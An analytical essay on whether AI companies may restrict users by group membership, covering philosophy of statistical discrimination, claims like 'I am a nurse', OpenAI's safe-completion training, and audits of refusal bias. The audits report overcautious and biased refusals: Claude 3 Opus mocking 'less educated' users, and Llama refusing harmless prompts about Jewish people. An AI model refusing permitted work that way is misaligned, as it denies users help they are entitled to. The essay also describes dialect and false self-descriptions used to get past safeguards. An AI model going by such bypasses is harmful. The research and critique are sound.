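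Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that we treat people as individuals when we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. On this view, a company that knows only a user's country can take it into account without wronging the user in this way, but it would wrong them if it had a year of their harmless conversations and looked only at the country. The proposal also implies that we fail to treat someone as an individual when we leave out a relevant group statistic, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean when they demand that people be treated as individuals.

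Eidelson (2013) based the demand on autonomy instead in *Treating People as Individuals*, and developed the argument in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, an article on how the US Supreme Court reasons about race. On this view, people are individuals in a morally important sense because they can reflect and choose, and over time their choices make their lives and characters partly their own. To respect this, anyone who judges a person must give reasonable weight to evidence of that person's own choices, where it is relevant and reasonably available, and predictions about people must leave room for them to choose differently in future. Eidelson's example of disrespect is an employer who rejects an applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. The record is about the applicant alone, so even individual evidence can be used disrespectfully if it leads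 someone to overlook how the person has since changed.

On this account there is nothing inherently disrespectful about a statistical inference, even from race. Respect can require one. If bias has distorted the indicators in a college application, an admissions officer who ignores race will misread what the applicant has achieved. (Eidelson adds that some acts are insulting because of what they have come to mean in a society, which can be a reason to avoid them anyway.)

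Eidelson's version seems the most defensible. It replaces premise 4 with the narrower claim that a company wrongs a user if it lets a group statistic displace evidence of the user's own choices that it has or could easily get. This permits a cautious limit on all new accounts, since an account opened this morning has no history to ignore, but not the same limit on a penetration tester whose account has five years of authorised work behind it. However, a broad reading of "reasonably available" evidence would require companies to collect more information about people before restricting them, and some users would rather face a group rule than hand over their employment history.

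### Which group?

The statistic also depends on which group the person is placed in. Suppose a company finds misuse in one of every 200 new accounts that pay by prepaid card, and in one of every 20,000 accounts that belong to certified penetration testers. A certified tester who opens a new account with a prepaid card belongs to both groups. The two rates differ by a factor of 100, though each is correct for its group.

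This is the reference-class problem. The traditional advice is to use the narrowest class for which there are good statistics. But the company may have seen only six new, prepaid accounts of certified testers, too few to show anything, and if it keeps adding details, the class shrinks to one person. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that this affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. He separated the question of whether a person has a single true probability from the question of which probability should guide our beliefs. His response was to treat probability as fundamentally conditional. On this view, there is a probability of misuse given a prepaid card and another given a certificate, but the tester has no probability of misuse apart from such conditions.

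Everyone belongs to many groups, so "people like you are risky" is incomplete until somebody says which group they mean, and they can choose badly. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, describes a consultant who knows that almost all the women at a firm are administrative assistants, sees a woman in the corridor and assumes she is one. But she may also be older than any of the assistants, wear a business suit and be walking out of a private office. Each of these facts places her in another group, with a different proportion of assistants. Gardiner argues that people tend to focus on gender or race even when a less conspicuous feature would be more informative.

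Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistics alone cannot solve the reference class problem for a single person, but that making many predictions at once helps to reduce it. If two ways of grouping users give conflicting scores to thousands of accounts, a company can in principle investigate a sample and see which scores were closer to the truth. This improves its scores overall, but it doesn't tell the penetration tester why the company grouped them with prepaid card users. The company may also have too few confirmed cases to run the comparison.

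### Do moral stakes change how much evidence is enough?

Some philosophers hold that a belief needs more evidence if it could wrong somebody. This view is called moral encroachment because it lets moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified, which philosophers have usually thought depends on evidence alone.

Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* starts with a social club that has 500 guests, five of them black, and 50 staff, all of them black. A member called Agnes sees a well-dressed black man by the coat check and concludes that he works there. Since 50 of the 55 black people in the building are staff, she has a 91% chance of being right. How much evidence is enough for a belief can depend on what is at stake. Most of us would believe that it will rain tomorrow on a 90% forecast. A waiter's being "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts is enough for a diner who merely dislikes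 them, but not for one who could die from eating them. Basu argues that Agnes's belief has high moral stakes because the club's racism produced the pattern she relies on, so 91% is not enough. In Basu's view, she would wrong the man even if he did work there.

The philosophers Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger defend a version that puts more weight on exceptions. As Basu summarises it, if someone reasons from a group to one of its members and forgets that the member may be an exception, they make both a moral mistake and a mistake about evidence. According to Gardiner, Moss applies this even to beliefs about what is probable, so Agnes could not avoid the mistake by thinking "he is probably staff".

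Gardiner objects that moral encroachment leads to odd combinations of beliefs. It is harmless to believe that a randomly chosen person probably has brown eyes. Brown-eyed people are overrepresented in prisons, so the same belief about a randomly chosen prisoner has better support. But because imprisonment is morally loaded, moral encroachment seems to imply that the better-supported belief is the unjustified one. Similarly, a teacher who believes that half the class will do better than average and refuses to believe anything about the other half may be kind, but is not reasoning well.

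Gardiner also thinks that ordinary mistakes explain most of what is wrong in the examples. The club scene comes from the life of the historian John Hope Franklin. A white woman at his own club in Washington ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was about 80 and, unlike the attendants, was not in uniform, so anyone who considered all the evidence would not have taken him for staff. When someone has only a statistic to go on, it usually supports only a belief that something is probable, which they should drop as soon as they learn more. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* raises a different difficulty, which is that high moral stakes make some racial generalisations easier to justify rather than harder.

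Gardiner's explanation is convincing for Franklin's case but less so for Basu's cleaner version, in which staff and guests dress alike. Requiring stronger evidence doesn't explain that version very well either. Basu notes that people resist the inference about the man however high the percentage goes, and if it would still feel wrong at 99.9%, the problem can't be that 91% falls short of a higher threshold.

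An AI company can avoid part of this dispute by acting on a probability without believing that the user is guilty. That doesn't work if it accuses the user. Thomson pointed out that saying "I know" invites other people to rely on the speaker's word, and that a jury's "guilty" goes further because a penalty follows. Similarly, a company that tells a user "you broke our rules" needs evidence that this particular user did. It doesn't need that evidence to say "we don't offer this to accounts we haven't verified", which makes no claim about what the user has done.

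### Blame, prediction and precaution

Collective guilt, strictly speaking, is guilt that a person bears for what other members of their group did. Many philosophers deny that it exists. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, considered it an especially certain ethical principle that nobody can be responsible, in the ethical sense, for another person's conduct. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, argued in a 1968 paper that one person can be liable for what another did, as when an employer pays for an employee's accident, but that guilt does not transfer. Hannah Arendt, responding to Feinberg in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), agreed that there is "no such thing as being or feeling guilty" for events in which one took no active part.

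Karl Jaspers faced the question in Germany just after the Second World War, in lectures that became *The Question of German Guilt*. He distinguished criminal guilt, for breaking the law; political guilt, which citizens share for what their state does; moral guilt, which each person must settle with their own conscience; and metaphysical guilt, for failing to show solidarity with other people while they suffered. He thought a whole people could bear only political guilt. Germans could owe reparations together, but it made no sense to charge them all with a crime.

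Feinberg also distinguished four kinds of group liability, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*: liability without any fault, liability where members share a fault that only sometimes contributes to the harm, liability where every member contributed, and liability for a fault that belongs to the group as a whole but not to its individual members. Liability without fault is the most relevant to AI users, and Feinberg thought it defensible only in special conditions. His historical model was a medieval English system in which small groups of neighbours answered for one another's crimes. This made some sense because the neighbours lived close together and could watch one another. A software firm that loses API access over one employee's requests is in a comparable position because it can supervise its staff, but the citizens of a country cannot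 supervise one another's chats.

Collective-guilt reasoning, which holds a person suspect or blameworthy because others in their group did wrong, fails to separate blame, prediction and precaution, which need different justifications. Blaming a member for what others did is a mistake unless the member helped or encouraged them. Predicting a member's behavior from the group's record doesn't blame anyone, and the prediction can be sound if the reference class is sensible and the predictor considers what the person has chosen to do. Burdening everyone in a group as a precaution requires neither blame nor a belief that any given member is dangerous. Airport security searches all passengers on that basis, and few of them take it as an accusation.

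A precaution still has to be fair to the people it burdens. *Racial Profiling*, a philosophical defence of some police use of race, argues that under certain conditions the practice is neither unfair nor a violation of anyone's rights, but accepts that this depends on the racial group and the circumstances. That qualification matters because one person may lose only ten minutes to a search, while for another it may be the fifth that month and one more sign of how the police see people like them.

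### Three cases

Suppose first that a company refuses to write working ransomware for anyone. The rodeo comparison fails here, because the organisers wanted to take money from A as a wrongdoer, whereas this rule treats everyone alike and blames nobody. Even so, Eidelson's condition can apply. If the company could easily confirm that a penetration tester has a contract for this kind of work but doesn't check, the tester can fairly complain that it has ignored relevant evidence of what they do. The complaint is weaker if the request is more dangerous or contracts are easier to forge.

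Suppose the company answers a question about software flaws for everyone except the citizens of one country, because some of them have carried out attacks and not because a sanctions law requires it. If it regards the rest as tainted by the attacks, it is blaming them for other people's deeds, which is indefensible. If it is only predicting, it has to explain why it chose citizenship over profession, payment history or the content of the request, any of which may be better evidence about the user. Most people also never chose their citizenship and cannot change it by behaving well, so the rule gives them no incentive to behave well and no way to escape it. As a precaution, the rule puts the whole burden of everybody's safety on a group whose members mostly did nothing. In the earlier example, group membership changed the right decision only for harms of a middling size, so the company could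 often treat all users alike and lose little. A nationality rule based on suspicion is hard to justify as a standing policy, though it could perhaps be justified in an emergency, for a short time and with an exception for people who can show a good record.

The third case is an account that a company bans because it resembles accounts it has already banned. Whether the ban is fair depends on what explains the resemblance. If the account shares a payment card with the banned ones, like the 200 accounts in the earlier example, a single operator would explain both the old abuse and the new account, just as one drunk driver would explain both of Thomson's crashes. The suspicion then passes the causal test, even though it came from a similarity score. If the account shares only a language, working hours and an interest in the same kind of software, as thousands of innocent people's accounts may,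 its owner is in the same position as the spectators at the rodeo. A classifier can give the same score in either case, so before a ban somebody has to check which features produced the score and whether an innocent user would be likely to share them. If nobody has time to check, the company can slow the account down or ask its owner a question without calling the owner an abuser.

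## Should a model answer differently because of what users say about themselves?

A company that asks a user for an explanation must still decide how much to believe the reply. Anyone can type "I am a nurse", and a model usually can't check. But many people who say it are nurses, and a model that ignored everything users said about themselves would be a poor assistant. Current models do respond to such statements. Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked nine models neutral-sounding questions, with and without a stated motive, in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025). The models often answered in full when the motive was harmless and held back when it was malicious.

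### A thousand people who say they are nurses

Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 people sending the same message also applies to what users say about themselves, because an honest nurse and a liar who type the same words get the same reply. On this view, a claim matters if it changes the mix of people sending the message, which depends on how often innocent and malicious people each make it.

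Suppose 1,000 people ask at what dose a common sedative becomes dangerous, and ten of them want to harm somebody. Half of the other 990 are nurses and say so, while only one of the ten malicious senders claims to be a nurse. Suppose also that refusing a malicious sender prevents only $1,000 of harm on average, because many of them could find the dose in a reference book, and that refusing an innocent sender costs $5, as in the earlier examples.

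| Senders | Innocent | Malicious | Harm prevented by refusing | Cost of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, if the model ignores claims | 990 | 10 | $10,000 | $4,950 | Refuse |
| Those who say they are nurses | 495 | 1 | $1,000 | $2,475 | Answer |
| Those who do not | 495 | 9 | $9,000 | $2,475 | Refuse |

Here the unverified claim should change the answer. Believing it gives 495 nurses what they need, at the price of helping one liar.

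The result depends on lies being rare. If three of the ten malicious senders posed as nurses, refusing everyone who claims to be a nurse would prevent $3,000 of harm at a cost of $2,475, so the model should refuse them too. Lies are likely to become more common once people learn that the claim works. Students and novelists may also start to make it. If everyone says they are a nurse, the claim carries no information and the result is the same as in the first row. Asking for convincing detail about the ward doesn't help much, because a liar can get another chatbot to write it.

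What users say about themselves is also unnecessary if the request is mild enough. If refusing a malicious user prevented only $200 of harm, the model should answer everybody, including people who say nothing about themselves.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask how to make a nerve agent, and some say they are nurses whose hospital is preparing to treat victims of an attack. If a refusal prevents $10 million of harm per malicious sender on average and still costs $5, refusing is right unless fewer than one sender in two million is malicious. If ten of the 1,000 are malicious and half of the innocent senders say they are nurses, answering those who make the claim is right only if no more than about one malicious sender in 40,000 would make it too. Far more could, because they only have to type a sentence. Refusing also does little harm to the honest nurses, because treating victims requires knowledge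 of symptoms, antidotes and decontamination, which the model can give to anyone.

Some statements count against the user who makes them, such as when someone asking about whittling a knife mentions killing a sister. A model can give these statements more weight without checking them, because users have little reason to invent them. A few will be jokes or lines from a story, but refusing those requests does little harm.

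### When the claim is a lie

A thief could pose as the shopkeeper in the earlier example to learn about shoplifting methods. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly says that a person who gives false context to get help is at least partly responsible for any resulting harm, and that Claude has behaved reasonably if it did its best with a sensible reading of the information it had.

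This seems right about blame for a single reply, but the policy behind the reply may still be a bad one. A pharmacist deceived by a skilled forgery has done nothing wrong, but one who supplies opioids to every caller claiming to be a doctor has, because that pharmacist could have foreseen the lies and easily checked. In the sedative example, the company can predict that about one in 496 self-described nurses will be malicious, though not which one, and it accepts the resulting harm for the sake of the other 495. That may be a good choice, but the company makes it and the eventual victim has no say. The company can therefore reasonably defend answering the sedative question by saying that the user lied, but this would be a very poor defence for explaining how to make a nerve agent.

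### OpenAI's default of good intent

The Model Spec's "Assume best intentions" section has root authority, so neither businesses building on OpenAI's models nor their users can override it. When an instruction is ambiguous, the assistant should presume that the user has the goals of an ordinary, reasonable person, means well, and weakly prefers things like kindness and truth. It should refuse only when the rules require it. The assistant should tell a user who types only "legal insider trading" how company insiders can lawfully trade shares, without lecturing them about crime.

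That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026 but mention no change to this default in either. The August update concerned teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in questions, outdated guidance for older models, and candour about what the assistant can do, along with some small edits.

OpenAI also forbids the assistant to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A malicious user would give whatever answer gets help, and an innocent one might feel accused. But a nurse who happens to mention the job may get a fuller reply than an equally honest nurse who doesn't, and the assistant isn't allowed to correct this by asking the second nurse why they want the information.

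The default does not apply in several situations. Some information is off limits whatever the context, as in the nerve-agent example. Claiming to be a chemist or a historian doesn't entitle a user to a methamphetamine recipe with quantities and temperatures.

The assistant must also refuse once a user states an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information to somebody else. For example, it should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre for anyone who asks, but not for a user who says they want help building the bomb. The formula for the volume of a sphere is in any school textbook, so this refusal can hardly prevent an attack. OpenAI's reason is instead that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

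OpenAI applies the imagined-senders view most clearly to political persuasion. In one of its examples, a user who says he is a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the assistant to talk him out of voting for a candidate. The assistant may point to issues that could interest a parent, but it should offer only general arguments for the other side. If it tailored its persuasion to him, anyone could evade the ban on targeted manipulation "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". Even if the father is honest, the model would have to write the same message for a campaign worker who used his description.

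OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for measuring how closely the models follow it.

### Limiting the answer instead of judging the person

The nurse example assumed that the model must either answer or refuse. A model that can give part of an answer has less need to guess who is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The researchers criticize earlier training for teaching models to judge the intent a prompt seemed to show, a judgment that depended too much on wording. They gave o3, an older OpenAI model, two versions of a question about igniting a material commonly used in fireworks, both asking for the same technical figures. The model supplied the figures when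 the question read like an engineering problem, even though the user didn't claim to be an engineer, and refused when the question opened by asking how to light the material at a distance.

Safe completion trains the model to judge what its reply contains. In the first stage, the researchers give a reasoning model prompts with the relevant safety policy, record its reasoning and answers, and discard the unsafe ones. They then train the new model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompts alone. It learns to choose between a full answer, a general one without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

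In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces replies and the training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is a score for helpfulness and *s* a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes serving the user's underlying goals with a safe alternative. With some invented scores, a complete set of dangerous instructions might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, which earns nothing. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, and a general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6. The model therefore does best by helping as far as the policy allows. The formula does permit some trading between the two scores. A borderline reply with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5 earns 0.45, which loses to the general explanation here but would win if the best safe reply were only 0.4 helpful.

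OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may, for example, give a broad overview of well-known car-theft methods. A user's reassuring self-description therefore makes less difference to what the model will answer. But the model should still refuse a user who clearly says they want to cause harm, even when the information itself is permitted.

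To test the method, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and generated four replies to each prompt from every model they tested. They trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the refusal-trained one on benign and malicious prompts. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and saw broadly similar patterns, though these models differ in many other ways. In both comparisons, safe completion made the replies substantially more helpful and the remaining safety failures less severe.

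The matched pair is good evidence that the training itself made a difference, but some of the measurements are less reliable. A reasoning model labelled the intent behind each prompt from the text alone and tended to label arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. The helpfulness scores leave out unsafe replies, so the averages for two models can cover different sets of prompts. Tests on single logged prompts are also weak evidence about patient attackers who collect harmless-looking fragments over many conversations and combine them.

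Safe completion doesn't eliminate false positives either. GPT-5 answered the fireworks question by withholding the figures, recommending the manufacturer's data sheets and supervision by a licensed pyrotechnician, and offering a circuit template without numbers. It would still have treated a licensed pyrotechnician who asked the question as a possible bomber. The reply is much more useful than "I can't help with that", but it leaves out the numbers the user wanted. The company would need proof of the licence to release them safely, and verification schemes are meant to provide that proof.

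OpenAI made safe completion the refusal style in its Model Spec in September 2025, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on replies that are safe but still informative. *ALTSTEER*'s own method is more conservative than OpenAI's because it doesn't change which requests the model refuses. It only steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### How people take a partial answer

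Safe completion would be less appealing if partial answers annoyed people as much as refusals do. Zheng and colleagues compared reactions to the two with 480 participants in the United States. Each participant asked four chatbots two questions each, which gave 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded neutral, and the researchers assigned a motive for each one. A participant asking for classic jokes might be told to imagine being a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone looking for jokes to use against a particular group.

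The chatbot then showed a prewritten reply, either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, or "partial compliance", which gives general information without actionable detail. Participants rated the reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

Participants liked full answers best, whatever their assigned motive. Partial compliance was the least damaging kind of refusal, lowering every positive rating by less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Their ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what they expected, and the motive by itself made almost no difference. Yet the nine models used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal. Six systems that score replies, most of them reward models of the kind used in training, often ranked it last, which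 may partly explain why.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on better refusals rather than on detecting intent. The results support this as advice about keeping users happy, but they are not evidence about safety, because the study measured approval rather than harm, and participants playing malicious users also liked getting everything they asked for. The participants were also acting, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in role. Someone who pretends to want offensive jokes for a few minutes may not react like someone who wants them. The researchers also found that detecting intent accurately would still help, since it would direct refusals at the right people.

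A more awkward problem with partial compliance, as the study defined it, is that the reply appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, without indicating that anything has been left out. It may have been popular partly because participants didn't notice they had been refused. This hardly matters with jokes, but a nurse who mistook a deliberately incomplete answer about a sedative for a complete one could hurt a patient. GPT-5's reply about fireworks identified what was missing. A company may lose some goodwill by being this open, but it should accept that, because users who don't know something is missing won't know to look for it elsewhere.

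### When the same answer is unsafe for some users

What users say about themselves may be a reason to trust them, but it can also show that an ordinary answer would hurt them. A fasting plan that suits most adults could put someone who takes insulin in hospital. A model that gives everyone the same plan treats them equally but puts some of them at greater risk.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark that pairs requests with user profiles. A model passes if it takes account of what would be unsafe for that particular user. The widely used models the researchers tested generally did badly, but they improved when they had to reason about the user's situation before answering. This suggests that the models often had the relevant knowledge and failed to apply it.

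In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much background information about users improves the safety of models' answers. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas of life, with and without this information. Across six models, adding it raised the average safety score by 43.2%. They also built a system that decides which facts to ask for before it answers. It needed an average of 2.7 questions per user and improved safety scores by up to 31.6%.

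The background information in both benchmarks is always true, whereas real users can lie. This matters less than it did with the nurses, because hardly anyone gains by falsely claiming to be pregnant or diabetic to get a more cautious answer. A model can therefore usually accept a statement that calls for more care. Lying becomes a concern again with statements that remove a protection, such as "I'm over 18" or "my doctor has approved this diet", although the person most at risk from the lie is often the one who tells it.

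A larger difficulty is that many users will not mention the relevant facts, so a company that wants to tailor its answers has to find another way to get them. The useful details include a person's age, physical and mental health, finances, emotional state and any history of self-harm, which is a lot of private information to give for diet advice. If the company keeps this information, someone may steal it, or the company may use it for something else. For example, if a user disclosed depression for their own protection, the model could later refuse their chemistry question because of it. If the company instead guesses the facts from how a person writes, it risks treating people according to the average of their group, which researchers have looked for in audits of demographic cues.

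Age is the main basis on which OpenAI has adopted a different standard for a whole category of users. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. The assistant should refuse to engage in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with them, should not help them conceal harm, and should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult when it detects a credible risk. These principles apply to the whole group and are cautious for a mature 17-year-old, but applying them requires only the user's age rather than a medical history.

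A company can often protect a minority of users without knowing who belongs to it. If 1,000 people ask for a fasting plan and 20 of them take insulin, one sentence telling insulin users to see a doctor before fasting reaches all 20 without anyone having to disclose anything, and the other 980 lose a few seconds. A warning works less well when the content itself is the danger. A list of calorie targets can harm someone recovering from an eating disorder, who may read the warning and follow the targets anyway. If that person has mentioned the illness earlier in the conversation, the model should leave the targets out without requiring medical proof.

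## Do models and safety classifiers already treat groups of users differently?

A company can treat groups of users differently without adopting a rule about them. A model learns from text that people wrote and from people's ratings of its replies, and it may pick up those people's habits, including whom they trust. Researchers audit models for this by sending the same request many times while changing one detail.

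Some audits change the user. For example, researchers count how often a black man and a white man get an answer to the same question. Other audits change the group that the request is about, for instance by asking for an insult about Mexicans and then one about Canadians. In the first kind of audit, a higher refusal rate for one group means that its members get fewer answers, whereas in the second it may protect them from insults.

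### Saying who you are and sounding like it

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether a model reacts to what users say about their identity or to how they write. The study used two small open-weight models, which anyone can download (Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B). Each model had to write a one-sentence response to each of 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of".

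The models received each unfinished sentence in six versions. In three, the user said he was a black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in standard American English, African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore.

Qwen never refused. Gemma rarely refused outright, but it often replied without doing the task, for example with a request for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías call these replies soft refusals.

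| How the user presented himself | Soft refusals by Gemma | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Said he was black | 630 | about 29% |
| Said he was white or Singaporean (two versions) | 848 | about 19% |
| African American Vernacular English, no biography | 116 | about 5% |
| Standard American English, no biography | 95 | about 4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | under 1% |

After adjusting for differences between the sentences, Haq and Saldías estimated that users who said they were black were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be refused than users who said they were white. Users who said they were Singaporean were 1.8 points less likely.

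They conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. But most of the improvement seems to have come from leaving out the biography, because standard English without one produced slightly fewer soft refusals than African American Vernacular English did. Only Singlish did clearly better than standard English. The researchers also represented each dialect with a single instruction they wrote themselves (the one for African American Vernacular English began with "Yo"), which doesn't capture how much real speakers vary.

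Gemma also probably wasn't treating any of the users as dangerous. The prompts were half-sentences, so asking for the rest was an understandable reply. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and the user who said he was white received the most, 15. The audit is good evidence that mentioning race changes how Gemma responds, but poor evidence that Gemma treats black users as dangerous. Even so, a user who has to repeat a request more often because he mentioned being black gets worse service.

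The content of the answers changed too. When asked about the American politician Jesse Jackson Jr., both models mostly gave vague answers, such as mentioning "legal trouble", to users who said they were black or Singaporean. When the instruction was in dialect, the replies said plainly that he had been convicted of corruption. Across all the sentences, Haq and Saldías found that replies to the two dialects were slightly more negative about the people they described. A user might reasonably prefer the blunter answer, but users who get one version don't know that the other exists.

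### One model that refused some personas

A second audit found much larger differences, though in only one model. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) asked six models to fill in a 20-question survey about having had an abortion. The models answered as 627 personas, or invented people. As a group, the personas matched the age, race, education and religion of 627 American women who had completed the same survey in an earlier study. Each model answered three times for each persona.

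Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused at least once for 107 of the 627 personas. It refused for 61% of those who had not finished high school, compared with 4% of those with some college education. The refusal rate was 60% for personas aged 15 to 18 and 7% for those aged 19 to 24. Very religious personas had a rate of 43%, compared with 8% for somewhat religious ones. By race, the rate ranged from 8% for white personas to 75% for the 40 personas whose race was "Other".

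Some refusal messages said that the request involved a minor. This could explain part of the gap in refusals between education levels, since nearly all the teenage personas had a high-school education or less, but it cannot explain all of it. Even if every teenager the model refused was in the less educated group, the model still refused at least 36% of the adults in that group.

Sharma and colleagues say the model refused most often for personas who combined several signs of social vulnerability, such as being young, less educated and non-white. Some of the results fit this, but the model also refused for 17% of personas who were college graduates and 24% of those who were not religious at all, well above the rates for personas with some college or moderate religious belief. It may have been reacting to unusual combinations of details as much as to disadvantage.

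This is also weak evidence about real users, because the model was playing these women rather than answering them. Refusing to speak as a devout 16-year-old who has had an abortion is different from refusing to help her. The refusals were also inconsistent. The model refused all three attempts for only 17 personas, so trying again usually worked.

None of the other models, including OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4, ever refused. But a model can answer everyone and still judge people by their group. All five models in the main analysis described women with only a high-school education as more isolated than women with some college, whereas in the earlier study of real women, those with only a high-school education had reported slightly less isolation. Four of the five models also made black personas more worried about other people's judgment than white ones, although the real black women had reported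 less worry than the white women. The comparison comes from one sample of clinic patients, but it suggests that the models were making incorrect generalisations about groups.

### Football fans, villagers and newer models

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested whether a chatbot's refusals depend on the user. They sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation opened with a short biography of the user, followed by a request that the model sometimes refused, such as explaining how people cheat on tests.

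GPT-3.5 refused more often to argue for a political position when the user's biography indicated opposing politics. When asked to argue for a conservative position, it refused liberals 76% of the time and conservatives 44%. For liberal positions, it refused liberals 40% of the time and conservatives 68%. It also seemed to infer users' politics from other details. It treated older users, men, white users and fans of American football teams with conservative-leaning supporters more like declared conservatives. It refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than fans of any other team on every type of request. Compared with Philadelphia Eagles fans, the difference was 5% for prohibited information and 10% for left-leaning political requests.

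The model also refused requests for prohibited information more often from women than from men, and more often from Asian-American users than from other ethnic groups. These results are less reliable than the political ones. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each group, and when the researchers compared two sets of five for the same race, the refusal rates for prohibited information differed significantly. Some of the gap between races may therefore come from the wording of particular biographies. Li and colleagues also kept only requests that the model refused for some test users and answered for others. This is a sensible way to find bias, but it makes the gaps look larger than they would be in ordinary use, where a model answers most requests whoever sends them.

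In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user biography before each of 1,000 school-science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The questions were multiple choice and hardly sensitive. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated user who was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 had no such gap in refusals, but all three models answered less accurately for less educated users on at least one set of questions.

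Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language, such as imitations of broken English, in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Claude declined one question because it seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it answered the same question for other people. The researchers suggest that Claude's training taught it to avoid misinforming users who might not spot a mistake, which would make these refusals a misguided form of protection. But Claude also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects that included weapons, drugs and nuclear power, which looks more like suspicion.

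Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, and their findings have held up unevenly. The finding that models match their answers to users' politics has the best support in newer models. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight and three closed models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The study combined political views, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 user profiles and followed each profile with questions from national election surveys. Every model with enough usable answers shifted its answers in a liberal direction when the profile said the user was liberal, and in a conservative direction when it said the user was conservative. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects than stated politics.

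Users can reveal their politics without stating them. In the same study, changing a phrase such as "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants" in the same question reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of comparisons for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. These results cover the opinions in the models' answers, not refusals, so they confirm only part of what Li and colleagues found. The football result and the finding about Claude's treatment of less educated users both concern models from 2024. They are good reasons to test current models, but they don't show how ChatGPT or Claude behaves now.

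### When the request names a group

A model can ignore who the user is and still respond differently depending on the people a request mentions. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four collections of harmless and harmful prompts and collected more than 7.1 million replies. Two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer.

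Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a collection about demographic groups. The rate was 16.3% for harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% for those that mentioned Latinos. In one example, a user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, and Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, replied that it could not provide a response that people might see as discriminatory.

These rates come from prompts that researchers chose because they are hard for a model to judge. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.5% of a collection of ordinary sentences from Wikipedia. Refusal rates also vary widely between models. On the demographic collection, Llama-3-8B refused 17% of harmless prompts overall, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused 3%, and the larger and later Llama-3.3-70B refused 2%.

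Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused about 41% of the harmless prompts in another collection and complied with about 12% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both. A company that lets its model answer more harmless questions about Jewish life therefore need not expect it to produce more antisemitic abuse.

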